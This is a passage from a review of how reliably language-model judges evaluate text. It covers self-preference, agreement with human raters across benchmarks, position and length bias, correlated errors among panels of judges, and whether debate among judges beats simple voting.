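In *RankJudge*, judges seem to have had an advantage on conversations they had written themselves. GPT-5.5 wrote and verified the original conversations and came second of the 21 judges, while Claude Opus 4.7 came eleventh. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. Tang and colleagues attribute this to self-preference, but the same model had written both conversations in each pair, so a general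 preference for its own text would not have helped a judge pick the better one. The judge may instead have recognised how it writes a given flaw when instructed to.

That advantage might not extend to natural errors. A model that plants a mistake on request has been told what is wrong with the text, which isn't the case when it misunderstands a meeting. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would collect natural errors from several models and have each model judge its own and the others'.

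There is better evidence that different judges miss the same errors. Ghafouri combined the verdicts of six judges from three model families. The best single judge's flagging rate was 0.81 higher for faulty records than for correct ones. Combining the judges raised this difference to only about 0.85, because they largely made the same mistakes. Changing the judge therefore helps less than it would if judges' errors were independent. Adding a program that checked the records against fixed rules helped more. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the planted errors, and the judges and the program together caught 97%.

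### Does a judge favour its own output?

A judge could also detect the weaknesses in its own text and still score it too highly, which is called self-preference. This is hard to measure because a model that often picks its own answers may simply write better ones.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate judges' preference for their own answers from differences in quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored all the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to a question as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25 points. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in such pairs, then subtracted a baseline from comparisons that didn't involve its answers, to account for a preference for a certain position or style. For example, if a judge chose its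 own answer 60% of the time and the baseline were 52%, the bias would be 8 percentage points.

Among the 20 models, the more capable ones often showed no less self-preference than the others, and sometimes showed more. Having the judge compare the answers on several qualities, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced this bias by 31.5% on average.

The method depends on the answers being equally good, but the two scoring models agreed only moderately (Spearman correlation 0.658). On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the method's classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. Some of the measured bias could therefore reflect real differences in quality that the scoring models missed.

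Other differences between texts can look like favouritism. Ghafouri's judges at first seemed more lenient towards agents from their own model family, but the effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for the types of error in those agents' records.

Experiments support self-preference as a bias between answers of similar quality, but a judge with this bias may still catch mistakes in its own text. Self-preference would mask the error in the Ben summary only if the advantage a judge gives its own text were at least as large as its penalty for naming the wrong person. Yang and colleagues compared equally good answers, so their results don't show how often that happens. A planted-error test could measure it by having the same judge score correct and faulty versions of its own summaries and of other models' summaries.

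## How do judges compare with human raters?

Tests with planted errors show how many errors a judge misses, but not whether a person would miss fewer. To learn that, researchers have to compare how well the judge agrees with people and how well people agree with one another. In studies that report both, judges come close to human raters at choosing the text that people prefer. Results on factual accuracy vary more, depending on the model, the task and whose ratings serve as the standard.

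### The claim that judges match people

The best-known evidence that judges match people comes from MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 80 questions for chatbots, each with a follow-up, on subjects from travel writing to maths. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. The researchers also had GPT-4 compare every pair of answers in both orders, and counted a tie when its choice changed with the order.

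| Comparisons | GPT-4 and a person agree | Two people agree | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| First answers, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-up answers, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Follow-up answers, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |

The paper's headline claim of "over 80% agreement" comes from the table rows that exclude ties. For first answers, those rows leave out about 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. According to the vote counts, GPT-4 and the person gave different verdicts in roughly 460 of 1,343 comparisons, but they preferred opposite answers in only about 130. In the other 330 or so, which those rows exclude, one of them chose a winner and the other declared a tie.

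Leaving out ties makes a judge that overlooks errors look better than it is. If the judge rates a faulty summary and a correct one as equal, the result is a tie and isn't counted. Ties also arose differently for human raters and GPT-4. The instructions asked people to use the tie button sparingly, while every inconsistent verdict from GPT-4 was recorded as a tie.

The rate at which people agree with each other may be too low a benchmark for judges. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The researchers therefore also compared GPT-4 and individual people with the majority vote. With ties included, GPT-4 matched the majority in 67% of first-answer comparisons and an individual person did so in 81%. Without ties, the figures were 85% and 90%. This comparison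 favours people, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. A fair figure for human raters probably lies between their agreement with each other and their agreement with the majority.

As with the older metrics in section 3, judges agreed with human raters more often when the systems differed more in quality. Excluding ties, agreement rose from about 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

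When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have pointed out something they had missed, or its explanation may simply have been persuasive.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested much newer models. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, using three sets of paired answers:

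- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people had judged by preference.
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, on tasks that include maths and coding.
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

Some of the models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers switched this off or tightly limited it where they could, to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. The results may therefore understate what these models can do, especially on problems that require calculation.

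The table shows eight of the judges. Kappa is the chance-corrected agreement from section 3.

| Judge | MT-Bench: agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: kappa | RewardBench: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
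| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges agreed with people in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. With three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), chance agreement is about one third, and they write that agreement of 80% to 85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

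The formula for kappa gives a different result:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78$$

If chance agreement is 33%, a kappa of 0.48 implies a raw agreement of 0.48 × 0.67 + 0.33, or about 65%. Raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.48 could come from the same verdicts only if chance agreement were 71%. That would require the judge and the people to each choose one particular label, the same for both, more than 80% of the time, which is impossible with balanced labels.

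A better explanation, based on the paper's definitions and appendix, is that the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently covers all three verdicts. The implied 65% is also close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues measured for GPT-4 with ties included.

The handling of ties explains somewhat more than half of the gap of about 37 points, and the correction for chance explains the rest. Including ties lowers agreement from 85% to about 65%, a drop of 20 points, and correcting for chance then gives a kappa of 0.48. The split is nearly the same if the correction for chance comes first. Without ties there are two possible verdicts and chance agreement is one half, so 85% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.70. Including ties then lowers kappa by 22 points, to 0.48.

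RewardBench, which has no ties, supports this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with RewardBench's labels in 94.3% of cases, which gives a kappa of 0.886 if chance agreement is 50%. The reported kappa is 0.879, so the correction for chance explains almost all of the difference between raw agreement and kappa.

A kappa of 0.48 also looks less disappointing when compared with agreement between people. If chance agreement is one third, the 63% and 67% agreement between two people on MT-Bench correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.50, about the same as the judges'. Norman and colleagues are right that 85% sounds better than it is, but the low kappas reflect human disagreement over preferences at least as much as the quality of the judges.

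### Preference and correctness

The choice of benchmark can determine whether newer models appear to be better judges. Over two years of development, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, the kappa of OpenAI's models rose from 0.309 to 0.487 and then 0.606 on JudgeBench, but hardly changed on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457).

MT-Bench may understate improvements in judges because it scores them by their agreement with human preferences. If a judge catches a mistake that the human voters missed and therefore picks the other answer, its verdict counts as a disagreement. The same verdict would count as correct on JudgeBench, where the labels are based on which answer is objectively right.

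Judging correctness was hard for LLMs in 2024. In the original *JudgeBench* (2024) tests, GPT-4o scored 56.57% when prompted to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. Norman and colleagues measured 66.7% for the same model with a different prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6%, with a kappa of 0.875. The difference between the two models is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of 350 items.

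No people attempted the task in either paper, so these results don't show that Opus 4.6 judges correctness better than a person. A model that checks maths or code well may also still read a long transcript carelessly. But whether Anna or Ben moved the launch is a question of fact, so JudgeBench is a closer test than MT-Bench of what a judge needs to find errors in summaries.

The ranking of the judges also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. But the MT-Bench ranking is unreliable, because the fifth and seventeenth judges were only 0.035 apart in kappa, and with 2,391 comparisons, sampling error alone can shift a kappa by about 0.03 in either direction. On JudgeBench, the same judges span a range of 0.60, so its ranking is more useful to a developer, even though it has fewer items.

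Kappa is useless on RewardBench under the usual evaluation program, which always puts the better answer first, so that the correct label is always A. A judge that chooses A in 90% of cases is right 90% of the time, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. The same happens at any level of accuracy. Norman and colleagues had predicted kappas of at most 0.05 on this benchmark. After they shuffled the positions of the answers, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

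### Consistent judges with a position bias

Norman and colleagues also checked whether consistent judges were free of position bias by running the same comparisons several times and swapping the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an agreement between runs of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest position bias, choosing one position about 69% of the time, 19 percentage points above an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.2 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.4.

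A judge with a small average bias can still give unstable verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 2 points, but swapping the answers changed its verdict in 18% of comparisons, because the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Some were probably unrelated to position, since this judge was also the least repeatable. Tests of a judge should therefore report how often swapping the answers changes its verdict, as well as its average bias.

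Flips were more common on harder material. Across 17 judges, the average rate was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench (about 2%) than on MT-Bench (about 4%).

Earlier results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that position matters most when two texts are close in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude. It was consistent in 86% of maths comparisons and 36% of humanities comparisons. A summary with one wrong name is nearly identical to its corrected version, so their order could easily determine which one the judge prefers. Judging each pair in both orders reveals such inconsistencies but requires twice as many judgments. It doesn't identify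 the better text, because an inconsistent verdict is usually counted as a tie.

People can have position biases too, but neither study reports how strong they were among the human raters, so we can't tell from these studies whether judges are more biased than people.

LLM judges' preference for long answers seems to have weakened since 2023. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. In the 2026 study, the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The tests differ, and the newer one used a single prompt, so judges given other instructions may still favor long answers.

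### Judges and people on summaries

How well a model judges chatbot answers is a poor guide to how well it judges summaries, because a summary comes with a source to check. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) covers both tasks. Its collection, JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench), contains 20 data sets with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated. The researchers gave 11 models the original instructions for human raters, where these existed, and told the models to answer without an explanation.

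For some data sets, the researchers also estimated how closely one person's ratings matched the combined ratings of everyone who rated the same items. The table shows this figure next to GPT-4o's.

| What people and GPT-4o judged | Statistic | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman's correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
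| Generated recipes | Spearman's correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Chinese–English translations, 2020 | Spearman's correlation | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | Spearman's correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot conversations (Topical Chat) | Spearman's correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o did almost as well as a human rater on both sets of summaries and clearly better on recipes. A judge can exceed the human figure, which the researchers call an upper bound, because individual raters' errors partly cancel out in the combined rating (see section 3). The human figure is also slightly inflated, because each person's own rating is included in the combined rating.

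The same model did far worse on conversations and English–German translation than on summaries. Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably help. On medical safety questions, agreement was close to zero for every model in the main comparison, partly because models often explained or refused instead of giving a label, and the researchers replaced unusable answers with random ones.

#### Experts and crowdworkers

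How a judge compares with human raters also depends on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used the 1,600 news summaries in SummEval, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge was Qwen2.5 32B, and its scores were weighted averages, as in G-Eval. The table gives Pearson correlations, and the human columns compare one rater with the average of the others in the same group.

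| Quality | Judge and experts | One expert and the others | Judge and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Factual consistency | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge matched an expert on relevance but fell far short on factual consistency, where the error about Ben would show up. An overall average would hide this difference. However, the experts had an advantage because they rated the summaries in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, so 0.93 is probably higher than independent experts would reach.

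The judge's correlation with the crowdworkers was close to zero, although the crowdworkers agreed well among themselves. A larger judge would probably not have helped. As Narayanan increased the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' average score predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did.

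The crowdworkers seem to have responded to something other than the quality of the summaries. Differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article. High agreement among human raters therefore does not prove that they measured the intended quality. Narayanan doesn't claim that either group was right, and the study covers one data set and one family of judges.

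By contrast, Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Their experts and non-experts rated different data sets, so the difference in agreement could come from the tasks. Narayanan's comparison avoids this problem because both groups rated the same summaries, although the crowdworkers had only one round of rating.

#### Checking facts in two languages

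*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents MSumBench, which includes summaries of meetings. It covers 150 documents from six fields, in English and in Chinese translation, and has 2,250 summaries. Three people checked each summary sentence for factual errors and compared the summary with a list of key facts, much as in FineSurE.

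The human raters agreed more on key facts (alpha 0.79) than on factual errors (0.58). For meetings, the figures were 0.80 and 0.50. The judges also did worse on factual errors. GPT-4o's correlation with the human labels was 0.74 for completeness and 0.61 for faithfulness in English, and 0.71 and 0.52 in Chinese. Qwen2.5 72B did better on faithfulness, with correlations of 0.67 in English and 0.59 in Chinese.

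We can tell from these numbers which tasks were hard, but not whether the judges did as well as people, because alpha measures agreement on single labels, while the judges' correlations compare percentage scores for whole summaries.

The human labels also depended partly on language models. For each possible error, the raters read arguments that Llama 3.1 70B had written for and against the sentence, along with a provisional label. For key facts, they saw the model's answer and a short reason. In an earlier data collection, where raters saw only one model verdict, 95% of their mistakes matched that verdict. People who copy the same model will agree with one another, and perhaps with other models, even when they are wrong.

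The balanced arguments seem to have reduced this problem. The raters' balanced accuracy, measured against two experts' labels, was 93% in MSumBench and 80% in the earlier collection. The two collections used different documents and summaries, so the arguments may not explain all of the improvement.

#### Marking the exact words

People agree much less when marking errors than when rating a text. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowdworkers to highlight errors in 496 short machine-written summaries of hotel descriptions, with two people checking each summary. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of highlights with an F1 score, which is 1 if every highlight in each set overlaps with one in the other and 0 if none do.

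| Hotel descriptions | Two people | GPT-4o and a person | Gemma 3 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Longer | 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.16 |

On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's highlights overlapped with a person's about as much as another person's did, partly because it marked far more text. It made 298 highlights, while the two sets of human raters made 144 and 161. On the longer descriptions, it was clearly worse than a person. Another model, o3-mini, marked only a few errors. Those errors were real, but it missed most of the others that people reported.

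Matching these crowdworkers is a low standard, though. Each person's batch contained two obvious errors as attention checks, including a claim that a hotel in Dubai had views of the Hudson River. Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed, but only 24% of the crowdworkers caught both errors. Specialists from the hotel company then examined 60 of the passages that people had highlighted as errors and found nothing wrong in 32. The researchers suspect that people marked a statement as false when they couldn't quickly find it in the description.

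The models were better than most of the crowdworkers at noticing a blatant error, but the study can't show whether the models or the crowdworkers were better at noticing subtle ones. Showing that would require careful experts to label the whole collection.

### Medicine

In medicine, researchers usually compare judges with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies of judges on tasks such as diagnosis, counselling and clinical notes. It compiles results from the studies that reported one of three common statistics.

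| Statistic | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with experts | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pearson's or Spearman's correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The medians suggest that the judges are fairly good, but without matching figures for pairs of experts, we can't tell whether a kappa of 0.78 is as good as a second doctor's or much worse. The rows also combine different studies and tasks, so the small difference between the first two medians doesn't mean that chance agreement is low in medicine. In one study that reported both statistics, the judge agreed with the experts in 80% of cases but had a kappa of only 0.59.

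The way a study combines its experts' judgments can affect measured agreement as much as the choice of judge does. One judge had an agreement of 0.83 when it only had to match any one of the experts, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority. Matching any one expert gets easier as the experts disagree more, so their disagreement raises the judge's score.

A judge that agrees well with human raters on ordinary material may agree less well on faulty material. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human raters when it checked unaltered medical concepts, but 0.24 when it checked concepts the researchers had altered. This is a single result, but it is consistent with the planted-error studies in section 4.

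The review also describes a study of clinical summaries in which judges were poor at detecting hallucinations and repetition. In some cases, their scores correlated less with expert ratings than BERTScore did. Agreement tended to be higher on tasks with narrow questions and explicit criteria, such as checking individual facts in a hospital record, than on open-ended tasks, such as rating counselling.

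### How often researchers check

Many researchers use automated judges without comparing them with people. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, examined 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on methods for estimating how likely a model's answer is to be correct. Testing such a method requires deciding which answers are correct, and 61 of the papers used an automated judge for this. Only 14 of the 61 (23%) checked the judge against human judgments. The count includes word-overlap formulas and exact matching as well as LLM judges, and it covers one research area, so the share may be different for summarization.

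Ilia and Aziz also measured what can go wrong without such a check. They used people's labels of answers to factual questions to rank seven confidence-estimation methods, then repeated the ranking with automated judges. The human labels were fairly dependable, with a kappa between two labellers of 0.88 on one set of questions and 0.75 on a deliberately ambiguous set. For one model's answers, the method that came first by the human labels had an average rank of 1.5 with accurate judges but 6.0 with mediocre ones, so a researcher who relied on a mediocre judge would have rejected the best method.

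Researchers can safely rely on an earlier study's validation of their judge only if the judge's accuracy carries over to the new task. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on MT-Bench about as often as the best judges did, but on JudgeBench it chose the correct answer in only 66% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

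## Does discussion among several judges improve the verdict?

An LLM judge that gives the Ben summary a 9 might give it a 6 on another attempt, and a different model might detect the wrong name. Developers therefore often combine several judgments of the same text. The four main ways of doing this can correct different mistakes.

| Procedure | How it works | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | One model judges the text several times, and a program averages the scores or takes the most common verdict | Mistakes that vary between attempts |
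| Independent vote | Several models judge the text without seeing one another's answers, and a program counts the verdicts | Mistakes that only a minority of the models make |
| Discussion | The judges see one another's verdicts, usually with reasons, and can revise their own in one or more rounds | Mistakes that most judges make, if one of them can show the others the evidence |
| Review | A further model reads the judgments, then picks one or writes its own | Mistakes that most judges make, if the reviewing model recognises the better judgment |

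Most discussions end with a vote, so comparing a discussion with a single judge can't show whether the discussion helped or whether a vote without discussion would have been enough.

### Why a vote needs independent errors

Suppose that three judges are each right about 80% of summaries and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

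$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, and a vote of nine such judges would be right 98% of the time. If the three always give the same verdict, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Real panels fall in between. For example, if the judges always give the same verdict on 39% of the summaries and err independently on the rest, the majority is right 85.9% of the time.

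A majority vote is a poor way to combine judges that usually miss an error. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, the majority of a large group of independent voters is almost always right, provided that each voter is right more often than wrong. Judges don't meet that condition on the errors they usually miss. In the study of clinical notes in section 4, one of the improved judges flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission. If three such judges made independent mistakes, a majority of them would flag only 30.8%. Flagging a note whenever any of the three objected would catch 74.9%, but would also raise the false alarm rate from 6.2% to 17.5%.

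### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent real judges are of one another. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two data sets, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On a third, they chose the better of two explanations for an event. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. A fourth test used RewardBench, the collection of better and worse answers described in section 5.

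Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

A panel of $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ is equivalent to $k/(1 + (k - 1)\bar\phi)$ independent votes. On the first data set $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

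| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted majority if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Comparing the panel with the best judge slightly understates the panel's value, because nobody can identify the best judge without labelled data. On the first data set, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the vote scored 4.5 percentage points higher than a randomly chosen judge would on average. A panel is useful for a developer who doesn't know which judge to trust, because it reduces the risk of relying on a poor one.

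Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.44 when they came from the same developer and 0.39 when they came from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped either. Choosing a new panel for each text is more promising. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), juries chosen this way usually agreed with human ratings better than fixed juries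 and single judges did, in tests that included summaries.

Unanimous verdicts are less reliable than they look. All nine judges agreed on 319 items of the first data set and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on roughly 0.02%. Agreement was still informative, because the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items on which the judges disagreed. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) evaluated debating systems and found that accuracy estimates based on the judges' consensus did not reliably match the official scores.

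None of Kohli's tasks involves summaries, but the clinical study in section 4 found a similar pattern when it combined six judges. Voting removes only the mistakes that judges don't share, so they would have to learn something from each other to remove the rest.

### ChatEval and the case for discussion

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential attempt to have judges discuss their verdicts. It used several copies of the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and gave each copy a different role in its prompt. The roles were a member of the general public, a critic who questions the others' judgments, a news author who checks consistency with the source, a psychologist and a scientist.

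The researchers tried three patterns of communication. In the first, the copies took turns, and each read all the earlier comments. In the second, they all commented at once and read one another's comments before the next round, so that no copy had the advantage of going first. The third added another model that summarised each round. The copies didn't have to agree, because a program took the majority verdict or the average score.

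The first test set had 80 open-ended questions, each with answers from two chatbots. Three people had judged each pair of answers, and their majority verdict counted as correct. Two rounds of discussion between two copies of the same model raised accuracy from 53.8% to 60.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4. The three people averaged 71.7%. The gains amount to five more correct verdicts for GPT-3.5 and two for GPT-4, so the GPT-4 gain could easily be due to chance.

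The second set contained 360 chatbot replies that people had rated for four qualities. With discussion, GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.658 to 0.684. The correlation for naturalness rose from 0.532 to 0.630, but the correlation for groundedness, or how well a reply uses the facts supplied to it, fell from 0.774 to 0.722. The fall in groundedness is more relevant than the gains to finding false statements in summaries.

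ChatEval's gain in accuracy depended on giving the judges different roles. When both GPT-3.5 copies had the same role, accuracy was 53.8%, the same as a single copy's, and kappa was slightly lower (0.25 against 0.27). Chan and colleagues had set the models to give nearly the same output every time, so two copies with the same role would have started from much the same judgment, leaving little to discuss.

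Longer discussions didn't help, and neither did adding a fifth role. Judges were 60% accurate when they took turns commenting and 55% accurate when they all commented at the same time, a difference of only four questions.

The study did not test whether copies with different roles would have done just as well if they had voted without seeing one another's comments.

### Separating the vote from the discussion

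*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares voting with and without discussion, mostly on question answering rather than judging text. Five copies of a small model answered each question, and a program took the most common answer. Because the copies were all of one model, this first vote amounts to repeated sampling. The copies then saw one another's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds before a final vote. The table gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

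| Procedure | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five copies without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of nine kinds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |

The vote beat every kind of discussion on average, though for Qwen much of the difference came from arithmetic problems. Only one benchmark resembled a judge's work, because in it the models had to pick the answer that people preferred. Some kinds of discussion did slightly better than the vote on that benchmark; for Llama, the best reached 54.0% and the vote 49.7%. Both figures are so close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers that they are weak evidence about good judges.

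The paper also offers a mathematical explanation of why discussion might not help. Suppose a copy gives the correct answer a weight of $a$ out of a total weight of $A$, so that its belief in that answer is $p = a/A$. It then sees $N$ answers and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time that answer appears. If the copies that gave these answers have the same average belief, about $Np$ of the answers will be correct, and the expected new belief is

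$$\frac{a + Np}{A + N} = \frac{pA + Np}{A + N} = p$$

For example, suppose a copy of the model gives a weight of 3 out of 5 to "the summary names the wrong person", a belief of 0.6. It then sees five answers, of which three agree on average. Adding these to the earlier weights gives 6 out of 10, so the average belief is still 0.6. The belief may rise or fall in any single discussion, but the changes cancel out on average.

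The proof depends on the assumption that the copies count answers without weighing the reasons, so a correct answer that quotes the transcript has no more influence than a wrong one with no evidence. If judges can recognise the better argument, the proof doesn't apply to them. To show how much this ability could help, Choi and colleagues had copies keep any correct answer they gave. Qwen's accuracy in five-round discussions rose to 82.9%, well above that of the vote, but the procedure requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

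The result also seems to hold for newer models. In *CLIN* (2026), Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude scored short Persian literary texts and then commented on one another's scores. The discussion matched human ratings about as well as a majority vote did.

### Biases after a discussion or a review

Discussion could be worthwhile even without higher accuracy if it made judges less sensitive to irrelevant features of a text. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested this with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. The models compared pairs of chatbot answers, 480 from MT-Bench and 439 from a second collection. The researchers then changed the prompt in one of four ways and counted how often the verdict stayed the same:

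- They swapped the two answers, to test for position bias.
- They made one answer longer without meaning to improve it, to test for verbosity bias.
- They added a statement that most people preferred one of the answers, to test for bandwagon bias.
- They told the models to reason through the task before judging, to test for what the paper calls chain-of-thought bias.

In the discussions, one model judged the answers, a second criticised its judgment, and the first could then revise its verdict. This could continue for up to three rounds. In the reviews, a model read judgments from two to four models and either selected one or wrote its own judgment. The table shows how many MT-Bench verdicts stayed the same for two of the models. In the discussion columns, the critic was another copy of the same model. In the review columns, the model wrote its own verdict after reading four judgments.

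| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o-mini alone | After one round of discussion | As reviewer | Llama 3.3 alone | After one round of discussion | As reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped answers | 79.3% | 66.7% | 81.9% | 81.4% | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| Longer answer | 71.6% | 63.7% | 76.2% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 71.2% |
| Claimed majority | 74.6% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 78.3% | 75.6% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning first | 83.5% | 73.1% | 83.7% | 82.1% | 69.2% | 81.0% |

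Across all model pairings and all four changes, consistency fell by about 8 percentage points in the first round of discussion. It did not recover in later rounds, but fell little further. Reviews lowered consistency by only 1.4 points on average, and when they drew on three or four judgments, consistency did not differ significantly from that of a single judge.

Ma and colleagues interpret the fall as amplified bias, but part of it may be ordinary instability. Their prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, and a judge that wavered at random under criticism would also change more verdicts. A changed verdict isn't always worse, particularly when the model has just reasoned through the task. Because the study measures consistency rather than accuracy, it is good evidence that an adversarial critic makes verdicts less stable, but weaker evidence that it makes them worse.

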